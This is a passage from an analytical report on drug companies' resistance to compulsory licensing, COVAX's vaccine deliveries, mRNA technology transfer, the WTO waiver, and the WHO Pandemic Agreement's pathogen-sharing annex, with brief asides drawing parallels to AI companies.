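| Advance market commitment | More than 150 million children vaccinated; coverage caught up almost five years sooner than for rotavirus | Weak on cause; one scheme and one comparison | Donors with money, and a product close to completion |

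## Documents and disputes: how drug companies resisted

Between 2001 and 2024, 49 attempts to obtain a compulsory licence ended without one. Court files, leaked letters and emails released under freedom-of-information laws show how companies fought some of those attempts. Campaigners made much of this material public, and they had an interest in publishing whatever made companies look bad. Quiet bargaining leaves few records, so the best-documented disputes were probably more bitter than most.

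### The lawsuit against South Africa

In October 1997 South Africa's parliament amended its medicines law to lower drug prices. The amendments allowed parallel imports, required pharmacists to offer generics in place of brand-name drugs whose patents had expired, and set up a pricing committee. In February 1998 the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers' Association and some forty companies asked the High Court in Pretoria to strike down these provisions as unconstitutional.

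The amendment was milder than the reaction to it suggests. Health-e News' *Don't expect a flood of cheap AIDS medicine* (2001) pointed out that the amendment did not let anyone import or make generic copies of drugs still under patent. But the section on imports applied "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the Patents Act, and even lawyers who defended it in court thought it was imprecisely drafted. The companies could reasonably fear that a later minister would read the section as giving them the power to set patents aside.

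*Debunking 'Conglomo-talk'*, by Mark Heywood, is the fullest account of the case. Heywood ran the AIDS Law Project, whose lawyers represented the Treatment Action Campaign, so he writes as a participant, but he quotes the companies' sworn statements at length. He believes the companies also wanted to warn other developing countries against passing similar laws.

The lawsuit benefited the companies long before any judge heard it, because the new sections could not take effect while the case was pending. The health ministry was slow to answer the court papers and kept asking for postponements, and the companies readily agreed. One doctor whom Heywood consulted estimated that generic substitution would have saved 10 to 20 per cent of the R3.5 billion that private patients and insurers spent each year on brand-name drugs with generic equivalents. On that estimate, each year of delay was worth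 R350 million to R700 million to the industry, or roughly $40 million to $80 million at the time.

In January 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign announced that it would apply to join the case as an *amicus curiae*, an outside party that offers arguments to the court. The companies' lawyers refused consent and wrote that the case had no particular connection with AIDS medicines. Judge Bernard Ngoepe allowed the campaign to join on 6 March. The companies asked for at least four months to answer the campaign's evidence, and the judge gave them about three weeks.

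The companies' answer helped their opponents. They argued that most South Africans with HIV could not afford treatment at any price, so cheaper drugs in private pharmacies would help less than 1 per cent of the population. To show that the law was unnecessary, they listed the discounts they had offered the government, which made those prices public for the first time. Campaigners then demanded the same prices for private patients. The monthly cost of a three-drug combination fell from about R3,000 to R1,500 while the campaign was involved in the case.

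When the hearing resumed on 18 April, some companies arrived with their own lawyers. After a day of negotiation, all the companies withdrew unconditionally and agreed to pay the government's costs. By then protesters had demonstrated in 30 cities, and the European Union had called for the companies to drop the case. California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa*, a digest of press reports, gives two more reasons for the withdrawal. If the case had continued, the companies might have had to disclose their pricing policies, their profits and who had paid for research on AIDS drugs, and they were running these risks for what one radio reporter called "a very small" market.

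The companies still gained something from the case. The government had told the court it would use the disputed section only for parallel imports and did not intend to override patents. According to SECTION27's *Taking on Goliath*, the law took effect seven years after Nelson Mandela signed it. Patients in public hospitals gained little at first. On the day the companies withdrew, the health minister said the government still had no plans to provide HIV drugs.

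### Pressure through governments: Colombia and imatinib

Companies can also ask their own governments to act. The Office of the United States Trade Representative publishes an annual review, known as Special 301, of how other countries protect intellectual property. The office puts countries it has complaints about on a Watch List, or on a Priority Watch List if the complaints are more serious. It can also name a Priority Foreign Country, which opens an investigation that may end in trade sanctions.

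The United States put South Africa on its Watch List in 1998 after drug companies lobbied for the listing. It removed the country a year later, once American AIDS activists had made the listing embarrassing for the Clinton administration. *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025) describes similar American pressure on Brazil, Thailand and Argentina.

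A dispute in Colombia over the drug imatinib is unusually well documented. Imatinib, which the Swiss company Novartis sells as Glivec, turned a deadly leukaemia into a condition patients can live with for years. Novartis obtained a Colombian patent in 2012 and charged about $43 a tablet, four times the $10.50 local generic makers had charged, according to TNI's *Novartis vs Colombia*, an account by campaign groups. In November 2014, three Colombian organisations asked the health ministry to take the first step towards a compulsory licence.

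In June 2015 a Novartis manager emailed the US Commerce Department to ask that the American embassy write to the ministry in support of the company. The manager warned that a licence could set "a serious precedent" for research companies in Colombia. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group in Washington, obtained the email and published it in its *FOIA documents* (2017). The Swiss government had written to the ministry before the manager sent this email. *Leaked Letter Shows Pressure On Colombia Not To Issue Compulsory Licence* (New, 2018) reported that Novartis's chief executive also wrote to Colombia's president in 2016.

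In April 2016 the health minister, Alejandro Gaviria, announced plans to go ahead. The next day a diplomat at Colombia's embassy in Washington warned the foreign minister that the dispute could endanger American funding for Paz Colombia, a peace programme for which President Obama had promised $450 million. The diplomat also feared it could hurt Colombia's chances of joining a Pacific trade pact. KEI published the letter as *April 27, 2016 Letter from Colombian Embassy regarding Senate Finance, USTR pressure* (2016).

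The diplomat wrote this letter the day before a meeting with staff of the Senate Finance Committee, and was predicting how members of Congress close to the industry might react. TNI treats the letter as proof that the US government threatened to cut the peace money, which is a stronger claim than the letter supports. Fortune (2016) reported that the leaked memos described "intense lobbying pressure". KEI published a second leaked letter, with a reply from the committee's side that its staff routinely met foreign governments to ask about possible breaches of trade obligations. The documents show that Novartis sought American help and that Colombian officials feared the consequences, but not that any American official made an explicit threat.

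Novartis also threatened to take Colombia to international arbitration under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland, which allows Swiss companies to sue the state. It argued that forcing its price down to the generic level would amount to expropriating the patent. Nobody could be sure how such a case would end. The American company Eli Lilly had claimed $483 million from Canada for invalidating two of its patents, and later lost. But in 2017 Gilead settled an $800 million claim against Ukraine after the government agreed not to allow a generic version of its hepatitis C drug.

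In June 2016 Colombia declared that a lower price for imatinib was in the public interest, but did not issue a licence. Kilbride intervened for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Intervention as an Interested Third Party*, although the ministry was seeking only a price cut at this stage. The price fell by 44 per cent, which would bring the $43 tablet down to about $24, still more than twice what the generic had cost. Foreign pressure was probably not the only reason the government did not issue a licence, since Baker notes that Colombia's own drug industry and some officials also opposed one.

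South Africa came under pressure again when it began to rewrite its patent law. SECTION27's *Conclusion* describes a leaked 2014 industry plan to delay the new policy and pay "experts" to play down public health concerns. A year later, the American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa tried to make the country's trade benefits depend on dropping the reforms.

### Commercial retaliation: Abbott in Thailand

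A compulsory licence does not oblige the patent's owner to keep doing business in the country that issues it. In January 2007 Thailand issued compulsory licences for generic versions of Kaletra, an HIV drug from the American company Abbott, and Plavix, a heart drug. It had already issued one for another HIV drug. The Plavix licence was the first that a low- or middle-income country had issued for anything other than an HIV drug.

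Abbott responded by withdrawing all its medicines awaiting approval in Thailand and refusing to submit new ones. The withdrawn medicines included a form of Kaletra that needed no refrigeration, which matters in a hot country. Abbott put pressure on the ministry by keeping these medicines from patients, including some whose illnesses had nothing to do with the licences.

The patent owners also called the licences illegal because Thailand had neither negotiated first nor declared an emergency. TRIPS requires neither step when a government licenses a drug for its own public programmes. Thai officials had in any case met the companies repeatedly over two years without getting a price cut. The head of the World Health Organization confirmed in a letter that the licences were lawful, and no country challenged them at the WTO. The United States still moved Thailand to its Priority Watch List in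 2007, citing the licences as a reason. The American industry association had asked for Thailand to be placed in a harsher category, Priority Foreign Country.

Thailand kept its licences and issued four more for cancer drugs in 2008. Baker cites researchers who estimate that its licences gave 84,158 more patients access to the drugs over five years. In April 2007, Abbott cut the price of Kaletra to $1,000 per patient per year in more than 40 low- and middle-income countries.

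But Thailand has been reluctant to use the power since. Its officials may fear reprisals, though companies have also become more willing to negotiate and voluntary licences have become more common. Attempts to issue compulsory licences also fell worldwide between 2008 and 2011, which researchers attributed to the political opposition that followed the Plavix licence.

### Exclusive rights over trial data

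Before selling a new drug, a company must run costly clinical trials to show regulators that the drug is safe and works. A generic company normally skips those trials. It shows that its copy behaves in the body as the original does, and the regulator relies on the original trial results for evidence of safety and effectiveness. A rule called data exclusivity bars the regulator from relying on those results for a fixed period, often five years.

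Suppose a government issues a compulsory licence in 2026 for a drug whose data exclusivity runs until 2029. The generic company may lawfully make the drug but cannot get approval to sell it before 2029 unless it repeats the trials. Repeating them would be expensive and would mean giving some patients a placebo or an inferior treatment when doctors already know the drug works. Data exclusivity can block generics even where nobody patented the drug.

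TRIPS obliges governments to protect trial data against "unfair commercial use" but sets no period of exclusivity. The United States and the European Union have added one in many later trade agreements. Originators argue that trials are among the most expensive parts of drug development and that competitors should not benefit from the results without paying. This is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it does not show why exclusivity should continue once a government has issued a licence. Dunn and colleagues recommend that governments write their licensing laws so that a licence also suspends data exclusivity.

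Jordan accepted stronger intellectual property rules in a trade agreement with the United States in 2000. In *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007), Oxfam examined 103 medicines launched in Jordan since 2001 that had no patent there. At least 79 per cent had no generic competitor, which Oxfam attributed to data exclusivity. However, Jordan is a small market, so generic companies might have ignored some of these drugs anyway.

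### Donations, discounts and selective licences

Drug companies have often avoided having their patents licensed to generic makers by giving something away. In 2000 the Treatment Action Campaign demanded that Pfizer cut the South African price of fluconazole, which treats infections that kill people with AIDS. That October its chairperson, Zackie Achmat, brought 5,000 generic tablets back from Thailand, openly defying the patent. By December Pfizer had signed an agreement with the government to donate the drug to public clinics for certain infections. Patients there got it free, a price no generic company could have matched. But Pfizer chose which infections qualified, and it kept its patent and its private customers.

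In 2014 Gilead granted several generic manufacturers voluntary licences for its hepatitis C drugs and shared the know-how to make them. The licences helped more patients get treatment in the countries they covered, but they left out many middle-income countries, including Colombia, Thailand, Turkey and Algeria. A patient in one of those countries could be as poor as a patient in India and still have no access to the licensed generics.

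Health groups in Colombia petitioned for a compulsory licence on these drugs, but after six years the ministry had not reviewed the request. Malaysia, which the 2014 licences also left out, was preparing a compulsory licence in August 2017 when Gilead extended its voluntary licences to four more countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia still issued its compulsory licence the following month.

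IP Progress' *5 Reasons to Reject Compulsory Licensing*, an advocacy page that defends strong patents, cites what happened next as evidence against compulsory licensing. In 2018 Malaysia treated only 1,501 of its roughly 450,000 people with the disease using the drug it had licensed. Thailand treated more than 18,000 people under voluntary licences, and Vietnam more than 15,000. Malaysia treated fewer people even relative to its smaller population. But 2018 was the first full year of Malaysia's programme, and the number treated also depends on how many people a country tests. Thailand is also an awkward example of voluntary licensing, because Gilead had excluded it until Malaysia was about to act.

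Colombia later issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir because the existing voluntary licences did not cover the country. The health ministry declared access to the drug a matter of public interest in 2023, and in 2024 the patent office invited anyone interested to apply for a licence to supply public programmes. This was Colombia's first compulsory licence, and the government expected costs to fall by up to 90 per cent. The patent holders, ViiV and its parent company GSK, opposed the licence and then challenged its legality on appeal.

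The same country had backed down over imatinib eight years earlier. Baker credits the different result to persistent campaigning and a progressive government. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government had also stopped criticising compulsory licences in its Special 301 reports.

### The companies' case, and the evidence for it

The most important argument is about research incentives. In the South African case, the manufacturers' association told the court that without reasonable returns the search for an AIDS cure would stop, and the disease would end only with "the funeral of the very last carrier of the virus". CSIS argues more soberly that investors have to decide whether to pay for a drug's development before they know whether governments will respect the patent.

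Suppose a company starts ten projects at $200 million each, and one succeeds and earns $2.4 billion. The company makes $400 million overall. Governments will only want to license the drug that worked, so licences reduce the earnings from that drug but not the cost of the nine failures. If licences take away a fifth of the drug's earnings, or $480 million, the whole programme loses $80 million. If the countries issuing licences account for only 2 per cent of earnings, the company earns $48 million less, but the programme still makes $352 million and is well worth funding.

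How strong the argument is therefore depends on how much those countries contribute. Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan tested this in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (2012), which compared research on different diseases as countries adopted drug patents. Patents in rich countries were associated with more research. When developing countries introduced them, research did not increase, including on diseases that mainly affect the poor. This supports the companies' claim about their main markets but counts against extending it to poor countries. The evidence is less conclusive for large middle-income countries, whose drug markets have grown since the study.

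Gehl Sampath, Tulum and Lazonick (2026) argue in *Biopharmaceutical Innovation* that large drug companies are run to maximise payouts to shareholders, so high profits do not reliably fund research. If so, when a company loses revenue to generic competitors, its research spending need not fall by the same amount. But investors fund risky research because they hope for such payouts, so this criticism does not show that lower returns would be harmless.

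In the South African case, campaigners showed that universities had discovered two important HIV drugs, stavudine and abacavir, with public funds before companies took them over. The companies still had to bring the drugs to market, but they had not borne all the early risk.

The evidence better supports the companies' claim that weak patents delay new drugs. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman studied the launch of 642 drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Longer and stronger patents brought drugs to market sooner, and price controls delayed them. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation* (2014), Kyle and Yi Qian examined 60 countries after TRIPS and found that a drug without a patent was unlikely to be launched. Patented drugs cost more but also sold more.

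If a government abolished drug patents, companies might therefore not bother to introduce some medicines there. But both studies measured the effect of patent protection in general, and a country that occasionally licenses one drug may lose much less. Generic companies will also supply a country without patent protection if a donor guarantees large orders, as happened with HIV drugs in Africa. And when a company withholds drugs to punish a country for issuing a licence, as Abbott did, it is choosing to delay them.

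IP Progress cites a study that found HIV drugs made by local companies under compulsory licences cost 25 per cent more than the same drugs from international suppliers. This is consistent with governments having obtained larger price cuts by importing than by producing locally. But international buyers were mostly buying generics too, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a government should not have overridden the patent.

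The companies also argue that a licence for a complicated product is useless without know-how. CSIS gives the example of Tamiflu, the flu drug that governments wanted to stockpile in 2005 when they feared a bird flu pandemic. Several governments threatened compulsory licences, but none obtained extra supplies that way, and output grew only when Roche licensed manufacturers in China and India. CSIS concludes that voluntary licensing succeeded after compulsion had failed, but Roche may have granted those licences partly because of the threats.

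Finally, the companies say that poor clinics, too few health workers and low public spending keep more patients from treatment than patents do. For cheap drugs this is now largely true, as the damage from the 2025 aid cuts showed. The argument was weaker in 2001, when a year's treatment cost many times what an African government spent on each citizen's health, and ministries had little reason to train staff to give out drugs they could not buy.

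### When companies gave way

Novartis was fighting over a Colombian market worth roughly $47 million a year, about 1 per cent of Glivec's world sales, which came to $4.7 billion in 2015. A Colombian magazine asked the company's regional president whether it worried more about the signal to other countries than about Colombia itself. The executive said yes, because any country that took such a decision was "cause for concern" to a global company.

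This helps explain what companies were willing to concede. Novartis accepted a large price cut in Colombia, Pfizer gave fluconazole away, and Abbott reduced the price of Kaletra in dozens of countries. Each concession cost little compared with the company's worldwide sales, and none gave another government a licence to copy. The companies resisted much harder when a small country was about to set a legal precedent that larger ones might follow.

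Bad publicity influenced companies most when it reached their main markets. The South African lawsuit became a liability once European governments and American voters were paying attention, and by then the companies had little to gain from it. Threats to issue a licence worked when the government looked able to carry them out. Malaysia was already preparing a licence when Gilead changed its terms. No minister supported the petition in Colombia, so Gilead could ignore it. In most of these disputes several pressures arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the records which was decisive.

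## A test in an emergency: COVID-19 vaccines and the pandemic agreement

Generic companies could supply Africa with HIV pills without taking any away from patients in Europe. But in 2021 factories could not make enough COVID-19 vaccines for everyone, and every government wanted them in the same months, so each dose sent to Ghana left one fewer for countries like Germany. The rich governments that had paid for HIV treatment in poor countries were now competing with those countries for vaccines.

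### COVAX

In April 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, Gavi, the WHO and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, launched COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), 193 countries took part, and COVAX aimed to give them early access to enough doses for up to half their people. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries through an advance market commitment.

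COVAX offered rich countries a kind of insurance against ordering a vaccine that failed. Suppose each experimental vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. A country that orders only one has a 30 per cent chance of getting one that works, while a pool that orders nine has a 96 per cent chance. But a rich government could order six and reach 88 per cent without sharing the doses. Many rich governments signed several contracts of their own. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation for Gavi's board, found that COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to buy separately but had not foreseen how much or how aggressively they would do so.

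The target for 2021 was 2 billion doses, including 950 million for the 92 subsidised countries.

| Date | Doses COVAX had delivered |
|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | Fewer than 100 million |
| End of September 2021 | About 310 million |
| End of December 2021 | Almost 1 billion, 833 million of them to the 92 countries |
| March 2023 | 1.9 billion |

COVAX delivered less than half of its overall target but came fairly close to its target for poorer countries. The delay was a much worse failure than the shortfall, because about two-thirds of the year's doses arrived in the last three months, after the Delta variant had swept through India and Africa. By the end of December, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries.

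#### Why the doses came late

COVAX had little cash in 2020 because many donor governments needed months to approve their contributions. The United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in July 2020. COVAX reached its first agreement with Pfizer in January 2021, for up to 40 million doses, and did not sign with Moderna until May. Cooper and colleagues could not establish that earlier cash would have brought deliveries forward, even though this timeline makes late money look like the main problem.

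One reason for their doubt is that rich countries had already reserved so many doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo, writing in the BMJ, counted the orders that governments had placed by mid-November 2020, before regulators had approved any of the leading Western vaccines. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved just over half of about 7.5 billion doses. A company that had promised its first year's output to others had little left to sell to COVAX at any price.

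To supply the 92 poorer countries, COVAX relied mainly on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India halted vaccine exports, so the institute could not ship doses to COVAX. COVAX's partners warned in May that deliveries would be 190 million doses short by the end of June. Exports did not resume until November.

The countries waiting for vaccines could do little about any of this. Cooper and colleagues found that donors and industry in rich countries had shaped COVAX's original design, with hardly any involvement from the countries it was meant to help. Those countries had no claim against a government that had outbid them or closed its borders.

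In 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus, and COVAX began renegotiating contracts to avoid wasting doses. Vaccination still lagged, and COVAX's partners started a special effort in 34 countries where coverage was below 10 per cent. Some donated doses had arrived close to their expiry dates, and health ministries lacked staff and refrigerators. Gavi had approved $775 million for costs like these in June 2021, but little of it was available to countries by the end of that year.

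#### What COVAX achieved

The first COVAX doses reached countries outside India in February 2021, less than three months after Britain gave the first approved Pfizer dose. Poor countries have usually waited years for a new vaccine. COVAX also obtained the lowest prices on the market, and in 2021 it supplied 79 per cent of the vaccines that reached the low-income countries it subsidised.

Gavi (2023) credits COVAX with helping to avert more than 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Vaccination coverage in the 92 countries reached 57 per cent, against a world average of 67 per cent. Coverage varied widely among the 92. India, by far the most populous, raised their average by vaccinating most of its people, mostly with vaccine it made itself. Gavi has also cited an estimate that vaccines from all sources averted 13.3 million deaths in the 92 countries by the end of 2022. If both figures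 are roughly right, COVAX accounted for about a fifth of the lives saved there.

Gavi was assessing its own programme, and the result depends on how many doses countries would have found elsewhere. The poorest countries would probably have found very few. Researchers at Imperial College London, led by Oliver Watson, estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people by the end of 2021. COVAX therefore probably saved a great many lives, and would have saved many more if the same doses had come six months earlier.

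### Promises from companies

COVAX could only buy what factories made. Several companies and the WHO also announced plans that might have let more factories make vaccines.

AstraZeneca's promise did the most to widen access. Oxford University, which had invented the vaccine, gave the company exclusive rights in 2020, and AstraZeneca agreed to sell it at no profit during the pandemic and to keep doing so in poorer countries afterwards. In June 2020 it licensed the Serum Institute to make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries and taught its staff how to make the vaccine. Indian regulators authorised the Serum Institute's version about seven months later. AstraZeneca and its partners supplied about 2.5 billion doses in 2021, about two-thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries, including India.

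The terms were loose, however. AstraZeneca did not publish its costs, so outsiders could not check the price against them. South Africa paid the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose, more than twice what the European Union paid AstraZeneca. AstraZeneca also decided when the pandemic had ended. It began taking a modest profit on new orders in November 2021, 18 months before the WHO declared the emergency over. Poor countries had not obtained the promise themselves and could not enforce it. Oxford could ask for it because AstraZeneca needed the university's invention.

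Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". No company is known to have brought a copy of Moderna's vaccine to market as a result. A vaccine factory takes years to build and pay for, and investors could not tell how long the permission would last. In March 2022 Moderna narrowed the pledge to the 92 countries that COVAX subsidised, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement. An English judge ruled in 2024 that the original pledge gave the two companies no defence for sales made after Moderna changed it. Moderna could withdraw the pledge without anyone's agreement because it had not made it to any particular party.

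In May 2020 the WHO and Costa Rica launched a more ambitious scheme, the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), and invited companies to contribute know-how and trial data as well as patents. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the proposal "nonsense" and "dangerous". The pool obtained a Spanish antibody test in 2021 and a set of technologies from the US National Institutes of Health in 2022, including a way of stabilising the protein that many COVID-19 vaccines contain. It had no finished vaccine while doses were scarce. The first came from the Taiwanese company Medigen in August 2023, three months after the emergency ended.

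The Medicines Patent Pool had got licences for HIV drugs from several large companies, but those companies were giving up sales in countries where they earned little. C-TAP wanted Pfizer and Moderna to teach potential rivals a method that might also produce cancer and flu vaccines for rich markets, and no government was threatening them with anything worse if they refused. The United States had spent about a billion dollars on developing Moderna's vaccine and could have made sharing a condition of that money, but it had not.

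### Permission without know-how: the hub in Cape Town

In June 2021 the WHO and its partners announced a centre in South Africa where scientists would learn to make mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna sold, and then train manufacturers in other developing countries. A Cape Town company, Afrigen, chose Moderna's vaccine as its model. Moderna had pledged not to enforce its patents, and much about the vaccine was public, but the company declined to help.

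To make an mRNA vaccine, technicians use enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein. They purify the mRNA and wrap it in tiny fatty particles that deliver it into human cells. Afrigen knew the mRNA sequence, which had been published, but it still had to work out how fast to mix the ingredients, how to keep the particles the same size in a large batch, and which tests would detect a bad batch. Moderna's engineers had already solved these problems, but patents do not have to disclose every such detail.

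Afrigen made its first small batches by February 2022, with help from university scientists. But regulators judge a vaccine together with the process that produces it, so Afrigen could not take the shortcut that makers of generic pills use. It had to develop a reliable large-scale process and run its own trials. The WHO expected approval in 2024 at the earliest, and said the companies could bring this forward by sharing what they knew. When the emergency ended in May 2023, nobody had received a vaccine from the hub outside a laboratory programme.

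The Serum Institute had taken about seven months to get from licence to authorisation. Comparing it with Afrigen exaggerates the value of know-how, because the Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker and AstraZeneca's vaccine used a different technology. Still, Afrigen had to spend its first months rediscovering what another company already knew. AI developers rely heavily on secrecy and could withhold knowledge in much the same way.

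Another South African company, Aspen, had the know-how and licence that Afrigen lacked. Johnson & Johnson provided both, allowing Aspen to sell the vaccine in Africa under its own brand. But Aspen received no orders, because by 2022 donors had plenty of doses from elsewhere. New factories also need customers who will pay more, for at least a few years, to have a supplier nearby.

### The WTO waiver

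In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend much of TRIPS for the length of the pandemic. Governments would not have had to protect patents, trade secrets, copyright or industrial designs on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments, tests and equipment. Governments could already override patents with compulsory licences, but they often have to issue a separate licence for each patent, and an mRNA vaccine can depend on dozens of patents.

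More than 100 governments supported the idea. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed it, arguing that the existing flexibilities were enough and that shortages of skill and raw materials were holding back production. In May 2021 the United States unexpectedly backed a waiver for vaccines. This isolated the opponents, but they could still block it because the WTO takes such decisions by consensus. Countries with a large majority of the world's population sided with India and South Africa, but the two had nothing the opponents needed that they could use to bargain.

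Ministers agreed on a much smaller measure in June 2022. For five years, a developing country can authorise its companies to use the patents on COVID-19 vaccines and can export any amount of the output. This removed the TRIPS limit on exports and simplified some procedures, but most of the other powers in the decision already existed. The decision did not cover treatments or tests, which WTO members later failed to agree on adding, or require companies to disclose trade secrets. No government is known to have used it, which is unsurprising because COVAX already had more vaccine than countries were asking for.

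It is hard to say how much the original proposal would have achieved. Governments could have stopped punishing people who leaked trade secrets, but they could not have forced Moderna's engineers to go to Cape Town to help manufacturers there. The proposal might have worked better as a threat. During the talks, BioNTech and Moderna announced plans for factories in Africa, though Moderna shelved its Kenyan plant in 2024 for lack of demand. The companies may have wanted to weaken the case for a waiver, or they may have seen a market that later disappeared.

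### Influenza: a country with something to withhold

Indonesia had found a more effective way to bargain 14 years earlier, when it stopped sending flu samples to a WHO network around the end of 2006. For decades, national laboratories had sent the network samples for free, and it had passed them to vaccine makers. Indonesia, which then had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesians would probably be unable to afford or even obtain that vaccine in a pandemic.

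This was a dangerous tactic. Without samples, scientists could not easily tell whether the virus was evolving to spread between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if it had. But the WHO and the vaccine makers needed the virus, and only the countries with outbreaks could supply it. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

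Under the framework, a vaccine maker that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses from the network must sign a standard contract with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate about 10 per cent of its vaccine output in a pandemic, or reserve about 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price. Either share can be negotiated within a range of 5 to 20 per cent. The company can also supply antiviral drugs or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began.

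These contracts settle most of the questions that AstraZeneca and Moderna left open. A named company owes a stated share to the WHO once a pandemic begins, and the WHO can take it to arbitration. The main flu vaccine makers have signed. They needed the samples, and the expensive part of the bargain falls due only in a pandemic, which may be decades away. Supporters of the windfall clause hope AI companies will sign early for the same reason. Nobody knows whether the flu contracts will hold, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government could still forbid vaccine exports, as India did in 2021.

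### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this bargain to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after approving it in committee by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Russia and Iran, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes a fixed share of production as one of developing countries' main demands.

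The central exchange is in Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Countries will quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, manufacturers that join the system will sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic, each will make available a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as they come off the production line. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its output and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for sale at affordable prices, with some flexibility for companies that cannot manage as much. The WHO will distribute the products according to risk and need.

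| | Influenza framework | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Donated share of output | About 10%, if the company chooses this option | At least 10% |
| Share reserved at affordable prices | About 10%, if the company chooses this option | Up to another 10%, with flexibility |
| Licences for makers in developing countries | One of the options | An option, with terms still to settle |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet open for signature |

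A rough calculation shows what this could have done in 2021. By the end of June, health workers worldwide had given about 3 billion doses. A fifth of that is 600 million, more than six times what COVAX had delivered by then. But about 1.2 billion of the doses had gone to people in China, nearly all from Chinese factories. If Chinese companies had stayed out of the system, a fifth of the remainder would have been at most 360 million. Even this would have made a large difference when doses were scarcest, though it would have been much less than an equal share, since the 92 countries that COVAX subsidised contain about half the world's people.

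The calculation also assumes that governments will allow the doses to be exported. The contracts will bind companies, but the agreement says only that governments' emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". Those terms are loose enough that India could have used them to describe its halt on vaccine exports.

Governments bound themselves loosely on most other points too. They must adopt policies on attaching access conditions to publicly funded research, but can choose the conditions. They must "consider" setting aside part of their own vaccine purchases for poorer countries. Negotiators settled the dispute over technology transfer last, and the final text provides for transfer only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". A company could therefore still refuse to help a hub like Afrigen, as Moderna did in 2021.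 If one state accuses another of breaking the agreement, the case goes to arbitration only with both states' consent.

### The unfinished annex

None of this is in force yet. The rules for exchanging pathogens and products are to be set out in an annex, and governments cannot sign the agreement until the WHO's assembly adopts that annex. Sixty governments must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published after the ninth round of talks in November, confirms May 2027 as the new target.

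The annex has to define a "participating manufacturer", because a company outside the definition will owe nothing. It may also have to define an affordable price. South Centre (2025) records an Indonesian proposal to set that price at the verified cost of production plus a margin, with the size of the margin left blank. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the campaign group Third World Network, reports that negotiators were still discussing whether to exclude flu viruses, which already have their own framework.

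The hardest question is when a company's obligations begin. Suppose a laboratory in Uganda isolates a new virus and sequences it. Under the African countries' "federated" model, Uganda or a regional centre would keep the sample and the data, and a manufacturer could use them only after signing a contract with the WHO to share what it made. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis for a German political foundation, notes that both models include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample. But the Europeans object to imposing the same full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, which they believe would slow scientists down, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass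 the system.

Developing countries, by contrast, fear that a company will have much less reason to accept a costly contract if it can download Uganda's data first and negotiate later. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that both sides in any fair arrangement would want to know in advance what the other had promised.

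Both fears are reasonable. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on an open website, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without needing a sample. If companies had first needed to sign a contract, vaccines might have come later for everyone. But the same episode shows that Indonesia's tactic of withholding samples has become much weaker since 2006, because a country that refuses to send a virus abroad has little leverage once anyone has published the sequence.

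At the November talks, Pakistan argued that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful, timely and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies have some reason to care about the difference. They need physical samples to test their products, and they would rather not build a vaccine on data that a government could later accuse them of taking. They also benefit when countries report outbreaks early. These interests give poorer countries some bargaining power, but only if those countries act together.

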